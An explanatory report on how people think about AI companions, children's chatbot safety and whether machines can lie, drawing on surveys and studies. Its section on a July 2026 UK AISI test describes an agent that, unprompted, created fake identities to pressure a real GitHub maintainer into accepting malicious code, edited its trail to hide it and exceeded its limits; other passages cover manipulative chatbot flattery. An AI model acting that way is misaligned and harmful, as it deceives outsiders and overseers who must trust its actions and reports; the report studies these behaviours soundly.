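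Thinking of a companion as a fictional character explains more of the evidence than thinking of it as a tool. A reader can, without contradiction, love a character they know is invented and be upset when the character dies. This fits the user who knew that "Rui" was a model and mourned him anyway. Unlike a novel, though, a companion can detect that its user is about to leave.

Of the five mental models, only the salesman would make a user suspicious when a companion says "one more thing" at the end of a chat. But it would have been a poor guide to Luka's behavior in February 2023, when the company removed a feature that customers were paying for. It could also lead lonely people to reject help that works.

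Nobody has tested which of these ideas leaves people better off. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users' reactions to losing a companion depended on how much agency they attributed to it and how final the loss seemed. That suggests it matters what people compare a companion to, but people who are already more attached may also choose a more human comparison.

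### Reminders that "this is an AI"

An obvious safeguard is for the app to remind people now and then that they are talking to an AI. No published study seems to have tested such reminders in a companion app over weeks or months. The closest evidence is discouraging. The machine video, which was far more detailed than a reminder, did not reduce people's belief in LLMs' mental capacities, and the participants who lingered with Jessie already knew she was an AI.

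A reminder that the companion is software could still help someone who has gradually stopped thinking of it that way. It may matter more for children, who are more likely than adults to treat a chatbot as human, though Firmino and Vosloo warn that disclaimers may not be enough for them. A reminder could also harm a user who has just written that nobody cares about them, because they might take it as confirmation.

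Reminding users that a companion is a program tells most adults something they already know. A notice could instead tell them what surprised users in 2023 and 2025, such as "We may change or withdraw this character at any time" or "We earn more when you stay longer". The second example warns users about the company's motive. Such warnings have weakened political persuasion in some experiments, but they have not always worked when people were shopping. Cheng Yu's experience suggests that even knowing the exact date of a loss may not prepare someone for it.

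A fair test would randomly assign new users to the usual reminder, one of these notices or nothing, and follow them for several months. It would need to measure loneliness as well as time spent in the app, because a notice that made people leave sooner might also take away the comfort they came for. Meanwhile, companies can make changes that do not depend on what users believe. They can let people return to an earlier version, as Luka eventually did, and respond to a goodbye without trying to keep the user in the conversation, as Flourish did in all 200 of its tests.

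## “Stranger danger” as a warning about chatbots for children

Children are more likely than adults to treat a chatbot as human, so parents cannot count on them to remember that it is software. Some adults now apply "stranger danger", a warning children already hear about kidnappers, to chatbots. The phrase appears in the title of CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching* (2026), and two companies that sell family security software also use the warning. Qustodio's *Your child’s AI friend?* calls an AI companion "still a stranger", and Norton's *The Bots & The Bees* advises parents on how to update the "stranger danger" conversation.

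The warning gives children a simple mental model of a chatbot as an unknown adult who may mean harm. But the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children rejected the slogan long before ChatGPT existed, and some of its reasons apply even more strongly to chatbots.

### The missing-children panic

American national news rarely covered children abducted by strangers before the 1980s, according to *Stranger Danger!* (Wodda, 2018). That changed after several widely reported cases, including those of six-year-olds Etan Patz, who disappeared in New York in 1979, and Adam Walsh, whose death became known several weeks after he disappeared in Florida in 1981. In 1984, after a second newspaper boy went missing in Iowa, a Des Moines dairy printed information about both boys on its milk cartons, and dairies in other states did the same. Campaigners claimed that 50,000 children a year vanished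 without a clue, a greatly inflated number.

Children learned from the slogans "stranger danger" and "never talk to strangers" that the danger came from people they did not know and that they should keep away from them. Strangers do kidnap children, but extremely rarely. Wodda explains the fear partly by probability neglect, the tendency to focus on a frightening event and ignore how unlikely it is. People knew the names and faces of a few murdered children but saw much less about abuse within families, which is harder for journalists to report, sometimes for legal reasons.

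### Why the slogan lost support

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which bereaved parents helped to found, later turned against the slogan. By 2004 it was saying that "Don't talk to strangers" only confuses children (Collier, 2004, *Non-stranger danger*). Its safety director, Nancy McBride, gave the reasons in a 2005 statement, *Child Safety Is More Than a Slogan*.

McBride's first reason was that most abducted children know their abductor. According to NCMEC's *Straying Away from "Stranger Danger"* (2023), only 1% of the missing-child cases reported to NCMEC are the classic kidnapping that parents fear. Those cases also include runaways, so the 1% is not the share of abductions committed by strangers.

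She also argued that children don't understand the word "stranger". They often describe a stranger as someone "ugly or mean" and don't count friendly or attractive people. A person who has talked to a child more than once may no longer seem like a stranger. The rule can also put children in danger. Some lost children have delayed their rescue because they were afraid to call out to searchers they didn't know.

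The idea of a predator in disguise was also a poor guide to the early internet. Collier's *‘Don’t talk to strangers’* (2004) describes a University of New Hampshire study of sex crimes that began online, in which most offenders did not hide from their victims that they were adults interested in a sexual relationship. A child watching for adults posing as teenagers would not have been on guard against these offenders.

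NCMEC now recommends rules based on what people do instead of who they are. Parents can teach a child to get permission before going anywhere with anyone, and to tell a parent right away if anyone asks the child to keep a secret or makes them uncomfortable. NCMEC also suggests that families practice these situations through role-play.

### Reciting a rule and following it

Good experimental evidence supports having children practice. In *Teaching Self-Protection to Children Using Television Techniques*, Poche, Yoder and Miltenberger (1988) had an unfamiliar adult approach children in kindergarten and first grade and try to get them to come along. Three-quarters of the untrained children agreed immediately. Fewer than half of the children who took a standard safety program behaved safely, while a video combined with rehearsal was highly effective.

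An experiment on gun safety shows more directly that children can know a rule without following it. Gatheridge, Miltenberger and colleagues (2004) compared two ways of teaching six- and seven-year-olds what to do if they found a gun. One was a program from the National Rifle Association, and the other had children watch the right response, rehearse it and get feedback. Both groups learned to repeat the safety message, but when the researchers let the children come across a gun, those who had rehearsed were significantly more likely to do what the message said. Children who failed could still learn if a trainer stepped in and had them practice on the spot.

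A parent who asks "What do you do if a chatbot wants your address?" and hears the right answer has learned only that the child can repeat the rule. Rehearsing for chatbots would have to differ from rehearsing for strangers. A stranger's approach is a single event with a clear correct response, which is to refuse, leave and tell an adult. Children usually open the chatbot app themselves, and a conversation can move from homework to self-harm without a moment when they would think to leave. Families could instead rehearse specific events, such as a chatbot asking for a photograph or telling the child to keep something from their parents.

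### The stranger and the chatbot compared

| | The stranger in the slogan | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Unknown to the child | Familiar after a few conversations |
| Secrecy | Asks the child not to tell | Private by default, so the child can keep it secret without being asked |
| Flattery | A trick to win trust quickly | Agreement and sympathy, often for as long as the child keeps talking |
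| Requests for information | Wants to find or identify the child | Invites the child to confide, and the company may keep what they write |
| Physical threat | Abduction or assault | Cannot touch the child, but can give dangerous advice |
| Whose interest it serves | The stranger's | The company's, and sometimes also the child's |

The slogan fails most clearly when a child doesn't see the chatbot as a stranger. In *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*, Redeker (2026) describes how her daughter, then about seven, saw an advertisement for an AI friend app during a game. The girl asked to download it so that she could talk to it about her day when her mother wasn't around, although her mother was always at home. When Redeker said the app was not safe, her daughter objected that it looked fun and that "it's a friend," though she had not yet talked to it. If children can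 stop seeing a person as a stranger after two meetings, they may never think of an app as a stranger when it presents itself as a friend.

Some children feel that a chatbot knows them well. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, 25% (about 8% of all the children surveyed) said they sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. These children would probably not think that "Don't talk to strangers" applied to their chatbot.

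The slogan addresses only part of the problem of secrecy. Markus Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* quotes a case, said to come from a bankruptcy filing, in which a Character.AI character assured a researcher posing as a 12-year-old that "no one can see us." An adult who said this would alarm any parent, and a child who had learned to report requests for secrecy might recognize it. But children also keep quiet without any encouragement. In the Common Sense survey, 17% of those who had used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Only 33% of this group had told a trusted adult, while 53% had not and the rest preferred not to say. There were only about 140 children in the group, so the 33% could easily be off by 8 points either way.

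A companion chatbot can keep flattering a child for months, unlike a kidnapper, who needs flattery to work only once. *AI Companions*, a guide for parents from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, warns that companions agree with users instead of challenging them, which can distort a child's idea of real relationships. In Axios' *AI companions* (2025), the researcher Pilyoung Kim gives the example of a chatbot that says it understands the child better than their brother does. A child who expects flattery to end in an invitation to get into a car may see nothing wrong with a chatbot's flattery.

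The slogan works better for personal information. Children who have learned not to give a stranger their name, school or address can apply the same rule to a chatbot, even though the reason is different. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, told Education Week (2026) that confiding in a chatbot is "like giving your diary to AI and hoping for the best", because the company may use what children write as training data. However, the rule usually covers only identifying details, so a child could withhold their address and still describe their parents' divorce.

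The slogan also correctly suggests that the other party has its own interests. But it leads a child to imagine a person who wants to hurt them, when the more common problem is a company that wants them to keep using its product. A child who finds the chatbot kind may conclude that the warning was wrong.

Fear of physical attack is mostly misplaced because a chatbot cannot take a child anywhere, but a chatbot can still contribute to physical harm. In its advisory, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists inaccurate or dangerous advice about drugs, eating disorders and suicide among the risks. It also warns that frequent sexual conversations with an AI companion could make it easier for a human predator to groom a child. The original warning still helps protect children from human predators and from strangers they meet in online games.

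A child cannot follow "never talk to it" if a teacher has told them to use a chatbot for an assignment. McBride pointed out that adults often break the rule about strangers themselves, and many parents now use AI too. In the Common Sense survey, 44% of children who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet. NCMEC's newer rules transfer more easily to chatbots because they concern behavior. A parent only has to add "or any app" after "anyone" in "if anyone asks you to keep a secret".

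### What children know about chatbots

The Common Sense survey found that 86% of children had used AI. This figure includes the AI summaries above search results, which a child may read without choosing to use AI. Sixty-seven percent had used a chatbot, and even among 9- to 12-year-olds, 58% had.

Many of these children understood the privacy risk. When asked whether chatbots might use what people tell them to train or improve the AI, 71% correctly said yes, though most of them answered "probably" rather than "definitely". In a survey of 539 people aged 12 to 17 in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, only 27% were confident that AI companies put their safety first (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026, *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU*).

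Children did worse on a question about truth. Only 35% of the American children rejected a statement that AI can tell true things from false ones. Common Sense Media concluded that most children overestimate what AI can do, but the other 65% include children who said they did not know. The statement is also too simple to have a clear answer, because a child who has watched a chatbot find the mistake in a math problem has seen it tell true from false in that case. In its press release, Common Sense Media reported that only a third of children know AI cannot "reliably" distinguish fact from fiction. This wording describes the problem better, but the question did not include the word "reliably."

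"Stranger danger" teaches children to ask whether someone is good or bad. That does not address this error, because a well-meaning company can still sell a chatbot that gives a child a wrong answer about medicine.

Most children also prefer to confide in people. For feelings or personal problems, 56% would go first to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. A chatbot was the first choice of 14% of children who often felt lonely, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never did. A warning aimed at the average child could miss the children who rely on chatbots most, and a frightening one might make them less willing to admit using them.

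Children frightened away from chatbots could also miss out on some help, a much less dramatic version of the lost child who hides from rescuers. Of the children who had discussed feelings or problems with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. That is not a high share, but that information could matter to a lonely child who has told nobody else.

### What parents miss and what they imagine

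Some parents do not know that their children use chatbots. In the fall of 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*). Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did.

The 13-point difference could come entirely from the roughly three in ten parents who said they were not sure. If every parent who answered yes or no was right, a little over 40% of the unsure parents would have a teenager who used chatbots. The totals are therefore compatible with no parent holding a false belief. Some surely did, but counting them would require comparing each parent's answer with their own child's.

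About four in ten parents in the Pew survey had never talked with their teenager about chatbots. In the Common Sense survey, 44% of children said no parent or guardian had talked with them about using AI safely. Among those who used AI, the share was 41%. The results of the two surveys are close, but the questions differed, and children may forget a talk that their parents remember.

Parents also seem to overestimate how many children turn to AI for company. *Here are 3 big ways that parents and youth differ on AI* summarizes a survey of more than 1,200 American parents and 1,100 people aged 12 to 17. In the survey, 23% of the parents said young people used AI primarily for companionship, while only 8% of the young people said so. Parents underestimated more ordinary uses, such as searching for information, which 59% of young people said they did, 17 points more than parents had estimated.

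The survey appears to be the one Common Sense Media announced in March 2026, though the announcement does not include the companionship figures. Common Sense Media then ran what it called the same survey in Europe, where Della Volpe and colleagues found a similar gap, with 20% of parents naming companionship compared with 5% of teenagers.

The gap is hard to interpret. In the European report, parents said what "kids and teens" use AI for, while teenagers described their own use. A parent who knows that some children have AI companions could correctly name companionship even if their own child and 95% of others have never tried it. The teenagers' answers add up to far more than 100%, so people could name several uses. The American answers also total more than 100%, so the 23% who named companionship probably did not all mean that it was the main use. Teenagers may also have been embarrassed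 to report using AI for companionship, especially in Europe, where the pollsters reached them through their parents.

The number of children who use AI socially depends heavily on the question.

| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Della Volpe and colleagues, four EU countries, ages 12 to 17 | Using AI for companionship | 5% |
| Pew's main report, US, ages 13 to 17 | Having received emotional support | 12% |
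| Common Sense Media, US, ages 9 to 17 | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | About 32% |

The 32% is a share of all children and is equivalent to 37% of those who use AI. It includes some who had done this only once or twice. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which announced a 2025 survey, gives an even broader measure in its title. According to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from California's school boards association (CSBA), the main reasons were entertainment and curiosity, and 80% of users still spent more time with real friends than with AI companions.

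The surveys support Robb's description, quoted in BusinessGhana's *Parents think they know how kids use AI. They don't*, that a "significant minority" of children use AI in social ways that might make parents uncomfortable. A parent who reads only the last of these headlines might think such use is more common than it is, while one who sees only the 5% figure might decide there is nothing to discuss.

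### Official advice

Neither Australia's eSafety nor Pennsylvania uses the "stranger danger" slogan. Both tell parents to talk openly with their children, set limits with parental controls, find out what leads a child to seek comfort from a companion, and help the child cut down gradually. Some of Pennsylvania's wording closely follows eSafety's, so their agreement should not count as two independent judgments.

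They differ on whether parents should use a companion with their child. Pennsylvania suggests doing so to model safe use, whereas eSafety emphasizes real friendships, hobbies and the difference between artificial and genuine relationships. Pennsylvania's suggestion also fits poorly with *AI Chatbots* (2026) by AACAP, the American child psychiatrists' association, which says that AI companions "are not safe tools for children." A parent could resolve the conflict by practicing with a general chatbot instead of a companion app.

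Most children who saw something inappropriate did not report having told an adult, so the advice to talk without blame addresses a real problem. eSafety recommends telling children that their parents will help even if the children think they did something wrong. That is sensible, but the surveys can't show whether this reassurance makes children more likely to speak up.

Parental controls have a more direct effect. When Redeker's daughter tapped "download", Redeker received an approval request on her phone, so she could refuse. She still found the controls too much work and took the tablets away. Controls on a family tablet may also not cover a school computer. Parents cannot rely on the apps to keep children out either, since Bîzgă (2026) reports a later eSafety warning in *Are AI companion apps safe for kids?* that age checks are often weak or missing.

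The Common Sense survey gives some support to the advice to watch for loneliness. In it, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. But lonely children may turn to AI, or AI may replace friends, and a single survey cannot distinguish these explanations. Pennsylvania's warning signs, such as mood changes and falling grades, are good reasons to check on a child but could have many other causes. The weakest recommendation is eSafety's suggestion that parents explain how overuse can overstimulate the brain's reward pathways. A child is unlikely to change their habits because of a mechanism they cannot observe, and the surveys do not test whether it occurs.

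Neither government says it has tested whether its advice changes what children do. Warnings about an AI's motives have sometimes made adults less easily persuaded, but that does not show how children would respond.

A test for children could be modeled on the abduction experiments. With parents' consent, researchers could teach one group the slogan, teach a second group to report requests for secrets or personal details, and give a third group the same lesson as the second but also have them rehearse what to do. A week later, each child would use a supervised homework chatbot that asked for the name of their school and suggested keeping the chat private. The researchers would record whether the child answered, stopped or told an adult. They would also need a session in which the chatbot only helped with fractions, to check whether the training had made children afraid of harmless chats too.

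## Whether people think a machine can lie

One view among adults is that a chatbot cannot lie because a machine has no intentions. Another, familiar from films, is that a lying machine is a villain with a secret plan.

A machine can mislead people even if it cannot lie. Many definitions of lying require an intention to deceive, so people who say a machine cannot lie may be right about the word. But a machine can still produce a series of false statements that all serve one end, and someone who has ruled out lying may not look for the pattern. People who expect a machine to behave like a film villain will watch for hatred of humanity or a bid for power. They may overlook a machine that misleads someone to finish a routine task, or mistake a simple error, such as a wrong date, for part of a plot.

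### A robot at the hotel desk

In a typical lie, the statement is false, and the speaker believes it is false and intends to deceive. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer tested whether people apply this concept to a robot as they do to a human. He had 333 Americans read a short story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken knows that the manager, Mary, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and does not want visitors. When a guest asks to speak to her, Ken thinks she is in her office but says she is not in the hotel.

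Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot driven by AI. In one ending, Mary was in her office, and in the other, she had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was true by accident. The table shows how many participants answered yes to each question. The last two rows are calculated from the statistical models that Kneer published.

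| Did Ken… | Human, statement false | Robot, statement false | Human, statement true | Robot, statement true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lie? | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| intend to deceive the guest? | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| actually deceive the guest? | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human. Most said Ken had lied even when his statement turned out to be true, so they were judging what he was trying to do as well as what he said. But when the statement was true by accident, they were less likely to say the robot had intended to deceive than to say the human had. The 11-point difference in the share who called that statement a lie could be chance, or it could be a real difference that the experiment, with only about 70 people in each group, was too small to confirm.

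A bigger problem is that the story described what the robot "knows" and "thinks," so participants did not have to decide whether a machine can believe anything, which people who say machines cannot lie would dispute. Participants also had to answer yes or no, so a yes from someone who meant "lie" loosely, as in "my bathroom scale lies," counted the same as a literal one. Kneer cites related research in which most people declined to describe an AI's knowledge as merely metaphorical when given the option, which makes the loose reading less likely.

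Kneer called for replications with other stories and methods, but no direct replication seems to have appeared. In the closest later study, led by Andres Rosero of George Mason University, 498 people each read about one of three kinds of robot deception. They disapproved most when a robot hid an ability or internal state, such as a household robot concealing a camera, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*. They were more tolerant of a robot that lied about something other than itself, and 58% thought such a lie could be justified, according to Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024). The study did not compare robots with human liars, so it can't confirm Kneer's main result, but it suggests that people who accept that a robot can deceive still distinguish between its lies, as they do between a person's.

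### Banal deception

The media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for deception that requires neither a lying machine nor a person who means harm. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies the term to chatbots. A company makes its chatbot friendly and easy to use, perhaps with dots that suggest someone is typing. Users then draw on their experience of human conversation and come to treat the software as a partner who understands them. In Natale's words, they "actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception". ELIZA's users did much the same in the 1960s, though its design encouraged them far less.

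Zhan, Xu and colleagues add in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* that people normally accept what they hear as true until something seems wrong. A fluent, helpful chatbot gives them few reasons to check, so they can come to believe a false answer without anyone having planned to deceive them.

Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States, all of whom had already reported deceptive responses. Choosing from a list of types, 54% said they had received oversimplified answers, 47% outdated information, 40% factual errors and only 16% fabricated stories. Because the researchers recruited only these users, the figures do not measure how often ChatGPT misleads people. The researchers also chose the word "deceptive", and many people would call an oversimplified answer unhelpful without feeling deceived.

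The researchers then interviewed 12 of these users in early 2024. Nine said that ChatGPT does not deceive intentionally, because it has no consciousness. One of them, a robotics engineer, said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence."

This seems to contradict Kneer's result, in which 92% said a robot had lied. But Kneer's participants knew from the story what the robot believed, while a ChatGPT user sees only the answer. People may apply the same concept of lying in both cases and disagree only about whether the machine knew the truth. If so, someone who says ChatGPT cannot lie might change their mind about a system that gave the wrong answer despite having the right information.

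Incompetence explains many false answers well. One interviewee asked for a list of leading figures in marketing and got a mixture of real and invented names, which no one had an obvious reason to want. But incompetence alone does not explain errors that consistently favor one side. If a shop's chatbot always leaves out the cheaper product, the customer has reason to suspect more than a lack of knowledge.

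After receiving the misleading answers, 54% of the survey participants went on using ChatGPT as before, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. Half of the participants held its designers responsible, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% users. In the interviews, where people could name several parties, eight of the 12 interviewees named the developers and four named users. Only one held ChatGPT solely responsible, because it was the only party they had dealt with.

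The idea of banal deception could shift blame onto users, since it treats them as participants in their own deception. Narwane and colleagues acknowledge that calling users complicit may seem "harsh", but defend the idea because people who recognize their part in the deception may be able to withdraw from it. They want to raise awareness and give users tools that interrupt the conversation.

Their defense works only if contributing to a false belief is different from being at fault for it. A user who takes typing dots as a sign of thought has helped create a false impression, but the company chose to display the dots. The distinction matters most for people who are least able to withdraw. Narwane and colleagues discuss a lawsuit in which the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT made him emotionally dependent on it, and they accept that children are less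 able to resist. Their proposal for audits that follow conversations over time is more promising in such cases because it does not rely on the user to notice the problem.

### What users notice and whom they blame

A dark pattern is a design that steers people into something they might not otherwise choose, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for equivalents in chatbot replies. They interviewed 34 regular users aged 18 to 29 and showed them 11 pairs of replies, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral one. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

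| What the manipulative reply did | Participants who noticed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Simulated emotional or sexual intimacy | 31 |
| Recommended products nobody had asked for | 31 |
| Posed as a licensed counselor | 29 |
| Padded a simple answer | 19 |
| Flattered the user excessively | 17 |
| Used source material without disclosing it | 15 |

The overall recognition rate is unclear because Shi and colleagues report two figures. Participants recognized the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases (83%), but on average they recognized about 7.5 of the 11 manipulations (68%). The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer explained the manipulation. Both figures probably overstate how often people would notice manipulation in daily life, where nobody asks them to look for it or shows them a neutral reply for comparison.

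Participants noticed manipulation when it broke an obvious rule or got in their way, but often missed it when it seemed polite. When the chatbot in one scenario praised a user for giving up their medication, one participant found this "heart-warming". She felt deceived only after she read a neutral reply and wondered whether stopping the medication might be a mistake. Another participant, who rated her own knowledge of AI as low, took a potentially biased suggestion to be "objective fact".

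In 57 of the 310 cases where people noticed the manipulation, they preferred the manipulative reply anyway. One participant said that flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". But almost nobody who recognized the unrequested product recommendations preferred them, perhaps because it was easy to see who would profit.

Some participants explained the manipulation by saying the chatbot was trying to persuade them, while others said it was only predicting text. A third group said it had no inner life but still described it as if it cared or was disappointed. Shi and colleagues suggest that people who see an intention may trust the chatbot as they would a person, and that people who deny any intention may miss subtle manipulation. Both suggestions are plausible, but 34 interviews cannot establish either.

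People blamed different parties depending on what the chatbot had done. When it posed as a counselor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model, two the user and two nobody. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. A false license looks like something a company chose or allowed, while false references look more like a malfunction. Six participants blamed the user when the chatbot flattered excessively. Some were unsure, and one said that a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area".

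These judgments may affect what people do next. They may switch to another product if they blame the model, or complain to a regulator if they blame the company. Kneer warns that people who blame a machine for lying may excuse the humans who use it to deceive. If a political campaign used chatbots to smear an opponent, for example, voters might be angrier with the software than with the campaign.

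### The fake accounts of July 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent deceived, or tried to deceive, people in a way that is hard to explain as incompetence. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself and can use tools such as a web browser. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behavior.

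In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then used several fake identities it had created to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

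Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive. AISI described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task and acknowledged that its own choices had contributed. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behavior, because the agent also exceeded those limits in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

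Anthropic's first public statement was more about testing than about the model's conduct. It said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October the company was blunter, calling the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In its own October follow-up, AISI (2026) treated the incident partly as a failure of alignment, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given.

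The fake accounts have the first feature of a typical lie, falsity, because the people they represented did not exist. The agent created the accounts, so it also had the information that they were false. Whether it intended to deceive is harder to establish, because it may have treated the maintainer as part of the simulation. In that case, the fake accounts would be more like a bluff in a game than a lie to a person.

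*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility by recreating the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were not real, as it had in the original incident, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. The simulation defense is therefore weak. It remains unclear what, if anything, the agent believed when it made the accounts, but a maintainer who had trusted them would have held a false belief either way.

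### "It acts as if it wants something"

Someone who distrusts both the "no intentions" idea and the film villain can use what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. This means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, without deciding whether it really has them. The researcher Thilo Hagendorff takes a similar position in Marketplace's *AI is learning how to lie*. He says that language models have no intentions, but also describes giving one the goal of stopping a burglar from stealing and leaving the method to the model.

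The table compares what the three ideas would have led someone to expect of Mythos 5 in AISI's test.

| What happened | "It has no intentions" | "It is a villain with a plan" | "It acts as if it wants to finish the task" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It invented people to press a maintainer | Unexpected | Expected | Expected, if approval would help with the task |
| It disguised its earlier activity | Unexpected | Expected | Expected, since exposure would get in the way |
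| It did not try to break out of the test system or attack AISI | Expected | Unexpected | Expected, if neither would help |
| It took no unsanctioned action in 34 of 43 runs | Expected | Unexpected, unless it was biding its time | Not explained |

The idea of a deceptive machine as a villain fits this case better than skeptics might think. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. But the agent was trying to pass a test that its testers had set, so a person who expected a villain with a secret purpose would have been wrong.

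None of the studies above asked people what they expected an AI to do to its users or developers. Kneer's participants judged a robot in a story, and Zhan and colleagues asked about answers that people had already received. A survey could describe AISI's test and ask in how many of 43 runs the agent would take unsanctioned action against outsiders. People who think a machine has no intentions should answer close to zero, and people who expect it to be malicious should answer close to 43. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the actual number for Mythos 5 at nine. That number is only a rough basis for comparison, because agents that found material from earlier runs were not acting independently.

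The survey would also have to name the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such action in one of its 35 runs, while the other five models did so in none of their 44. A belief about what "AI" wants cannot account for differences like these. Models can also change quickly. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models recognizing that they were in a test. If they recognized the test, their good behavior is weaker evidence of what they would do outside one.

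When an AI has a task to complete, treating it as if it wants something is still the most useful of the three ideas. People can then ask what the system is supposed to achieve and whether a false statement would help. For example, someone who has told a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests has the most reason to check its report of success carefully, because a false statement there would do the most to make the task look finished.

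But the idea can explain almost anything after the fact, because one can always find a goal that fits. It predicts something only if someone states the goal first. It also encourages people to assume that an AI's words and actions will be consistent, as a reasonable person's would be. Mythos 5 could write that an attack would harm real people and still carry it out, so asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

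The idea that a chatbot has goals is least useful for explaining ordinary errors. A chatbot that gives last year's opening hours may simply have old information, and a user who looks for a goal may miss that explanation. The idea can also draw attention away from whoever is responsible. If a chatbot keeps recommending one brand of lamp, saying that it "wants" to sell the lamp predicts the next recommendation quite well, but the company that profits may have told it to recommend that brand.

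## How fast public beliefs change after a new capability

AI companies release new models every few months, and people's ideas about them may take years to catch up. To measure the lag, a researcher needs to know when a new capability became available, ask the same question in every survey, and decide beforehand what share of the public counts as having caught up.

### Measuring a lag

Choosing the start date takes judgment, because a laboratory may demonstrate a capability years before a cheap product offers it, and criminals may adopt it even later. For deception, the best date is probably when the public could first buy or download the tool, because people could encounter it from then on.

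The researcher then asks comparable samples of the public the question at regular intervals and records when the proportion giving the answer passes the chosen share, such as half of adults. A researcher who chose the share after seeing the results could produce almost any lag. For cloned voices, the survey would have to ask whether software can copy a particular person's voice, whether a copy of a relative's voice could fool the respondent, and whether the respondent has arranged a way to check a caller's identity, such as a code word. The surveys should start before the capability arrives, because some families may already have had code words by then.

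For simple facts about use, repeated surveys are enough to estimate how fast the public changes after a release. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of American adults said they had ever used it in July 2023, 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. If the share grew steadily between the last two surveys, it passed 25% around the end of April 2024, about 17 months after the release, give or take a few months for sampling error.

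Even this series changed its question wording between surveys. Gottfried and colleagues' best-known result is that overall chatbot use rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, but the first survey asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot and the second asked "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would say yes to the first question and probably no to the second, so the real rise may be larger than 16 points. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, an ABC News article (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), describes the 49% as people who had used chatbots "before", which hides the difference.

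Nobody can do the same calculation for cloned voices. The tools were available by March 2023 at the latest, when the FTC warned about them. That May, the Pew Research Center (2023) asked Americans what a deepfake is, and 42% chose the right definition, which covered fake audio as well as images and video. Another 50% said they were not sure, and 7% chose a wrong answer. But a person can know that software copies voices without knowing the word "deepfake", and a single survey can't show when the share of people who know this passed 25% or whether it has since reached 50%.

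Data on belief and action are no better. Surveys about people's confidence in spotting fakes used different wording in different countries. A fifth of Australians had a family safe word in September 2025, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with. The available data therefore can't show whether the lag for cloned voices is one year or five.

### What repeated surveys show

Most repeated surveys ask about awareness and use. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 26% of American adults said they had heard or read a lot about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), the share reached 47% in 2025 and barely changed in 2026, at 48%. When AI is constantly in the news, people may need to have heard more about it before they say "a lot", so the same answer could reflect more exposure in 2026 than in 2022.

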